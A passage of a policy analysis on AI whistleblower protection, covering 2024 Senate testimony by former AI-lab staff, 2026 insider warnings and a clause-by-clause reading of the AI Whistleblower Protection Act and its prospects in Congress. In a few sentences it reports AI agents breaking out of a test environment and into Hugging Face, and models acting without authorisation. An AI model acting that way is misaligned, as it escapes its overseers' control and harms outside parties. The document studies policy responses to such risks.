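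Toner traced the gap in whistleblower law to the absence of AI regulation. Without it, many of the practices that worry insiders are legal. She imagined an employee trying to guess whether a problem was enough of a financial issue for the SEC to cover it. She concluded that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules".

Blumenthal called this "really important" and agreed that a strict reading of whistleblower law might not cover a company's failure to build safety features into a product. He then moved on to bonuses and promotions without promising a whistleblower bill or an addition to the framework.

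Hawley took no part in the exchange. He had thanked the witnesses at the start for "being willing to speak up", but his questions to Toner covered Altman's statements, OpenAI's safety procedures and China, and he asked nobody about whistleblower law. Hendrix's transcript shows him saying nothing after he called on Senator Alex Padilla, well before the subject came up. Hawley later cosponsored Grassley's whistleblower bill, so his silence should not be read as opposition.

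### Would regulation slow innovation or help China?

Hawley said witnesses had been telling the subcommittee for a year and a half that America must not lose the AI race to China and that Congress should therefore do little or nothing. Toner, who has lived in Beijing and studies Chinese AI, called this argument an all-purpose excuse. She said China already regulated its AI companies fairly heavily, and that those companies faced a weak economy and US export controls on advanced chips. In her written testimony, she judged China to be "far from being poised to overtake the United States". That assessment dates from 2024, and this part of her argument gets weaker as the gap narrows.

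At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked all four witnesses about the wider objection that regulation would hurt innovation. Toner's best example was credit cards, where new rules that made banks pay for fraud led them to invent better card security. She added that many people do not trust AI enough to use it, so safety rules could bring in customers, much as food standards do.

Saunders thought a large AI disaster would do the most harm to innovation, as Chernobyl did to nuclear power. He also said the United States would gain little from building the most advanced system if a foreign government then stole it. He wanted developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, with extra requirements only for models that had them.

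Mitchell wants the government to set goals and let developers decide how to meet them. A rule that banned models from inferring gender, for example, might stop a developer from checking whether its model discriminates against women.

Harris had the weakest reply. He argued that so many AI chief executives had asked for regulation that they could hardly expect it to impede innovation in every case, and he attached their quotations to his testimony. But in one of them, Amodei warned that rigorous standards could bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development", which he thought might be necessary. Harris had also watched industry lobbyists in California get "shall" changed to "may" in draft bills at the last minute, which makes a requirement optional. Companies would not lobby for that change if they expected binding rules to be no burden.

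The replies support testing, disclosure and whistleblower protection more strongly than they support licensing. A licence that the government can refuse is meant to delay some products, while whistleblower protection does not by itself delay any. The main risk that whistleblower protection poses to a company is that a worker will reveal trade secrets.

Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, made the same argument at a hearing in September 2026, saying "What we don't want to do is fall behind China", according to Roll Call.

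### How the testimony has held up

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but doubted that it would be ready in time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps in 2026 to pause training while they investigated models that had acted without authorisation. This went beyond making statements, since a pause delays a company in a race it badly wants to win. But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

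Saunders thought it plausible that someone could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in as little as three years. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He also saw at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years. Counted from the hearing, both periods run until September 2027, though the absence of a catastrophe by then would not disprove the 10% forecast.

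One of the dangers he named was AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she testified beside him. The break-in showed that the kind of attack he described was possible, though it was not a catastrophe.

### The staff warnings of September 2026

All four witnesses in 2024 had left the companies they criticised, but two years later some warnings came from people who still worked there.

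Jacob Coxon resigned publicly around 8 September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

Two of Anthropic's research leaders backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Nolan compares this with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster from losing control of AI. The survey question had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's figure is more alarming than the comparison suggests. Samuel Marks,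 another team leader, said that more senior employees were generally more worried. Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, had written hours before Coxon's post that he was asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

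VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report critics' charge that both companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract rules that would favour them. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had a motive. But "we have no plan for controlling this" is an odd thing to tell investors, and Coxon had just quit. VandeHei and Allen also make a better criticism, which is that nobody can check such vague warnings. An inspector sent by Congress could have checked the security flaws that Saunders described, but could not verify a 10% chance of extinction.

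These posts probably don't show that AI employees can now speak freely without a new law. Hubinger and Marks gave opinions at a time when the heads of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). An employee who revealed a test result that the company wanted to hide would be taking a much bigger risk.

### Later hearings

Blumenthal and Hawley have continued to hear from technology insiders. In April 2025, Hawley's crime subcommittee heard from Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, about the company's dealings with China. In September 2025, the subcommittee that he and Blumenthal had once led heard from two former Meta researchers who accused the company of suppressing research on harm to children.

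AI insiders testified again on 30 September 2026, at the hearing on rogue AI agents, which Hawley chaired and in which Blumenthal took part. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and now runs the AI Futures Project. The discussion centred on liability and disclosure. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, asked for more public information about what the most advanced models can do and what incidents they have caused, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests models, wanted evaluations to be mandatory while a company is still developing a model or using it internally. The evaluation bill's bar on deployment covers neither stage, so for now the public depends largely on employees to learn what goes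 wrong during them.

Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October as the council considered a package of AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). She had also urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward.

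## How the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would work

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would bar employers from retaliating against workers who report certain AI dangers to the government or to their own managers, even when no one has broken a law. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five original cosponsors: Republicans Hawley and Blackburn, and Democrats Klobuchar, Chris Coons of Delaware and Brian Schatz of Hawaii. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, joined later, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, sponsored a matching House bill, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an announcement from Coons's office.

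Blumenthal is not on BillTrack50's list of cosponsors, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) still listed six cosponsors in June 2026. At the 2024 hearing, it was Blumenthal rather than Hawley who asked the witnesses about whistleblowers, but neither the framework nor the evaluation bill, which he wrote with Hawley, protects them. His absence from Grassley's bill does not show that he opposes it. Hawley has backed the bill from the start, though only Grassley and Coons are named on the version they filed as an amendment in June 2026.

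### What a worker could report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

The Act defines a security vulnerability as any lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Emerging technology means a system at or beyond the state of the art at the time of the lapse. This definition closely fits the security flaws at OpenAI that Saunders described, but it may not cover a worker's report that last year's model is easy to steal, even if that model is still dangerous. It also does not clearly cover a model that breaks out of its own test environment, as OpenAI's did before it reached Hugging Face, because the definition concerns people getting hold of the technology.

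That worker would have to rely on the definition of an AI violation. It covers any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, as well as any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Congress took the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protects federal employees, so judges have had decades to interpret it. Sayidali and colleagues point out that judges have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. In the case of Teresa Chambers, a US Park Police chief who lost her job after warning about understaffing, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. By those measures, an evaluator who finds that users can easily turn a model to cyberattacks has a strong case.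 A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade has a weaker case, despite the severity of the harm, because the researcher would struggle to say how it would happen or what the company should have fixed.

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is new to federal whistleblower law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete it. They argue that under this wording, a worker would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

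They somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill also protects a worker who is wrong but "reasonably believes" that the conduct qualifies. The wording creates a different problem for an employee who finds a danger and tells a manager the same day. The company has had no time to respond, so there may be no failure to report yet. A court might well protect the employee anyway, but Congress could settle the matter by removing the failure requirement.

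### Who is protected

The original bill's definition of a "covered individual" includes current and former employees and current and former independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues write that the 2026 amendment strengthens the bill by "extending protection to contractors as well as employees", which wrongly implies that the original leaves contractors out.

The bill also defines an employer broadly, as anyone in commerce who pays a person for work, so a hospital that uses a diagnostic model would have the same duties as OpenAI. But the bill would protect people only from retaliation by those who pay them. An academic who tests a model for free has no employer under the bill. An outside testing organisation could not fire an employee for reporting a danger at an AI company, but the AI company could cut off that tester's access to its models. The bill would offer no remedy, because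 the company does not pay the tester.

The bill protects workers who report to a regulator, the US attorney general, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, it protects reports to a supervisor or to anyone the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or fix the problem. It also protects testimony and other help with an official investigation. It does not list journalists, campaign groups, or colleagues without any authority over the problem as protected recipients.

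### An engineer who thinks a model is easy to steal

Suppose an engineer at a large California AI company believes that outsiders could easily steal the weights of its newest model. The engineer tells a manager, then a member of Congress, and finally a reporter.

| Report to | The whistleblower bill | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | Protected | Protected if the engineer has a safety role and either expects a catastrophe or believes the company has broken SB 53 |
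| Congress | Protected | The same conditions, if Congress counts as "a federal authority" |
| The reporter | Not protected | Not protected |

The first two reports are straightforward under the federal bill. A risk that frontier AI could be stolen is a security vulnerability, so the engineer does not need to predict deaths or show that the company responded badly.

SB 53 requires much more. It protects safety warnings only when the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A stolen file does not hurt anyone by itself, so the engineer would need good reason to think that the thief, or someone the thief sold the model to, could cause harm on that scale. SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself, which requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan that covers how they secure unreleased weights. If the company was ignoring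 its plan, the engineer could report that without estimating casualties. But SB 53 would not protect either report if the engineer's job did not involve managing critical safety risks.

If the company fired the engineer after the newspaper story appeared, the two earlier reports would still count as protected under the federal bill. The company would have to convince the Labor Department that it would have fired the engineer for the leak alone. It probably could do so for a leak of confidential security details.

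### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

Grassley's bill uses the complaint procedure from the airline law of 2000, which Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists among single-industry statutes. A worker complains first to the Labor Department, which investigates only if the worker can make an initial case that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The employer can end the investigation with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report, according to the Federal Register (2003).

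This standard is good for workers. It would have helped the safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 after she objected to a launch. She would have needed to show that her objections played some part in the firing, and OpenAI would then have had to prove its own explanation to a high standard. She would still have had to show that her objections were the kind of report the bill protects.

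If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, the worker can sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The bill does not specify whether the same standard of proof applies in court. Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same airline procedure, specifies that it does, and Grassley's bill would be safer with the same provision.

The bill's deadlines for suing are confusing. A worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after learning the key facts, and never after ten years. Gitau and colleagues take this to mean whichever date is later, but the bill does not say so. Read literally, the bill would apply the earlier date. That would make the ten-year limit pointless, so a court may adopt their reading.

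The much shorter deadline for complaining to the Labor Department could matter more. The airline law gives a worker 90 days, and the bill sets no other limit for this step. A worker must complain before suing, so one who waits four months could lose the claim. LegisLetter's heading "Up to 10 years to bring a claim" could therefore lead a worker to miss the deadline.

A worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The department or court can add any other appropriate remedy. The bill does not provide for rewards like the SEC's, as the National Whistleblower Center notes in *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

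It is unclear whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half is equity, double back pay for one year out of work comes to about $557,000 on salary alone and $1.1 million with equity. A worker might also lose vested equity, as OpenAI's exit agreements threatened. A court could treat that loss as compensable damage, but courts have often found such losses speculative. Sayidali and colleagues propose a sentence that would expressly define taking back equity as retaliation.

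Under the bill, no contract could waive a worker's rights, and an employer could not force a worker into private arbitration before the worker seeks relief. Had the bill been law, OpenAI's old non-disparagement clause could not have taken away a worker's protection for reporting to Congress.

### What the 2024 witnesses asked for

Saunders wanted the law to cover suspected harm to society as well as suspected lawbreaking, and the bill largely does this. Workers would also avoid the guesswork about the SEC that Toner described.

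The bill provides less of the practical help the witnesses wanted. It lets workers approach almost any agency but does not create the government contact point that Saunders requested, so an engineer with evidence of weak security would still have to work out whom to call. It also does not provide the advice before disclosure or the staff orientation that Mitchell suggested. It partly addresses her worry about legal bills, but only for workers who win their cases.

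The "contributing factor" standard is a better answer to her point about disguised retaliation. Nothing in the bill can guarantee that the evidence exists.

### Where critics want more

The bill's most important gap is that a company may still ask staff to sign a contract that appears to forbid reporting, although it cannot use the contract to defeat a worker's rights. A March 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that even unenforceable sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reports, because employees do not know that no court would enforce them. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to give AI workers an equivalent of the SEC's rule against such agreements. The SEC brought a record number of cases under its rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 also goes further than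 the federal bill here, because it forbids frontier developers to make contracts that prevent protected disclosures.

Gitau and colleagues would also extend protection to anyone with access to a company's non-public AI system under a written agreement, paid or not. This is sensible because outside testers are often the only people who see a model before release without depending on its developer for a salary. Congress fixed a similar problem in 2010, when it amended Sarbanes-Oxley to cover subsidiaries of public companies. The Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the law, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary.

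The Act's protection is also weaker for the many AI researchers whose visas depend on their employer, because losing a job can mean leaving the United States. Double back pay several years later does little for someone who has already left. The critics propose letting these workers stay and keep working while their complaints are pending.

They would also protect workers who report breaches of state AI laws. As written, the bill protects a worker who reports that a company has broken SB 53 only if the breach also involves a serious danger or a federal offence. States have passed most of the new AI rules, so this limit leaves out many of the laws an AI company is likely to break.

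Their proposed fines are harder to judge. The bill makes a company compensate the worker but does not otherwise punish it. Gitau and colleagues suggest a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. A large AI company would notice a fine that size, while it might not notice one worker's back pay. But the bill covers nearly every employer that uses AI, and fines on that scale for an ordinary dispute at a hospital or a bank would create strong opposition to a bill that has faced little so far.

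The same critics want to protect some workers who go public, for instance when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Some federal employees already have protection for disclosing directly to the public, though the critics call such disclosure unprecedented in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on flights. Protecting public disclosure would help when a regulator ignores a warning. It would also leave the worker to judge whether the regulator's response was adequate, and a mistaken disclosure about a model's weaknesses could help attackers.

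### The case against the bill

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets, and OnLabor treats this as one of the main trade-offs in any whistleblower law. An engineer's evidence of weak security could reveal how to break in. The bill limits this risk by protecting only "lawful" acts and only reports to managers and public officials. Some risk remains because the bill allows reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices are not all equally careful with secrets. Requiring sensitive technical details to go through a secure channel would reduce the risk without stopping anyone from reporting.

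A worker who reports a danger could also be sued for revealing a trade secret. Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has given immunity to people who confidentially tell officials about a suspected violation of law. It does not explicitly cover dangers that are legal, and Grassley's bill does not amend it. A worker sued over a report of a lawful danger could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, but would have to do so in court.

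Employers could also face weak claims. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a safety concern first, then blame the report for the dismissal. Under the airline law, as published on Justia, the Labor Department can make a worker who files a frivolous complaint pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. That would hardly deter an engineer on a frontier lab's salary. The initial screening is a better protection, and an employer that has documented the worker's poor performance should be able to defend itself. Gitau and colleagues want a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. Employers could rebut it, but it would make this problem worse.

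The bill's broadest wording deserves more criticism than it has received. It covers any federal offence committed during the use of AI, so an accountant who reports tax fraud carried out with an AI tool might qualify for protection. Protecting that accountant is fine, but a bill about AI danger is an odd way to do it, and business groups could reasonably object. LegisLetter lists one organisation that has lobbied on the bill, the software industry group BSA, which made eight filings but did not state its position in them.

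### The bill's path through Congress

Whistleblower protection has more bipartisan support than most AI policy. OnLabor notes that more than thirty senators belong to the Senate's whistleblower caucus. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* attributes growing conservative interest to distrust of big technology companies and publicity around OpenAI's contracts.

The bill has not advanced. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate sent his bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions because it concerns employment law. Only one of that committee's 23 members had cosponsored it by June 2026, according to LegisLetter, which had recorded no action since the referral.

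Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, a Republican from Louisiana, in June 2025 to support the bill. They included the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Encode AI. The groups argued that insiders had often been the first to disclose conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In December a coalition opposed plans to override state AI laws, arguing in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that the plans would remove critical protections for whistleblowers. Grassley's bill does not override state law, so SB 53 would continue to apply alongside it.

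Supporters gained two other routes in June 2026. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had pressed Altman about OpenAI's exit agreements, released a 269-page draft of a much larger bill, according to Tech Policy Press's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), combines whistleblower protections with transparency rules and independent verification for frontier AI. Sayidali and colleagues think its whistleblower clauses follow best practice "to an extent" and consider Grassley's bill stronger. They find the same gaps in both, on silencing contracts, unpaid testers and equity. One advantage of the draft over a standalone whistleblower bill is that its new duties for AI companies would give workers more violations to report.

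On 24 June, Grassley and Coons filed amendment 6115 to the fiscal 2027 defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as "nearly identical" to those in the whistleblower bill and call it the proposal's best chance of a vote, since Congress passes a defence bill every year. But senators filed more than 200 amendments that day, and the Congressional Record (2026) shows that the Senate ordered this one "to lie on the table", so it was available for a vote but had not been called up. The Armed Services Committee had already released its text of the defence bill the week before (Siegel, 2026, *Senate releases NDAA with permitting amendment*). To become law, the amendment would therefore have to be added to the bill on the Senate floor or in the final negotiations with the House.

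The Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add AI rules to the defence bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, an article from about October, so the text was apparently not yet final. In early December 2026, it was still unclear whether negotiators had accepted the whistleblower amendment.
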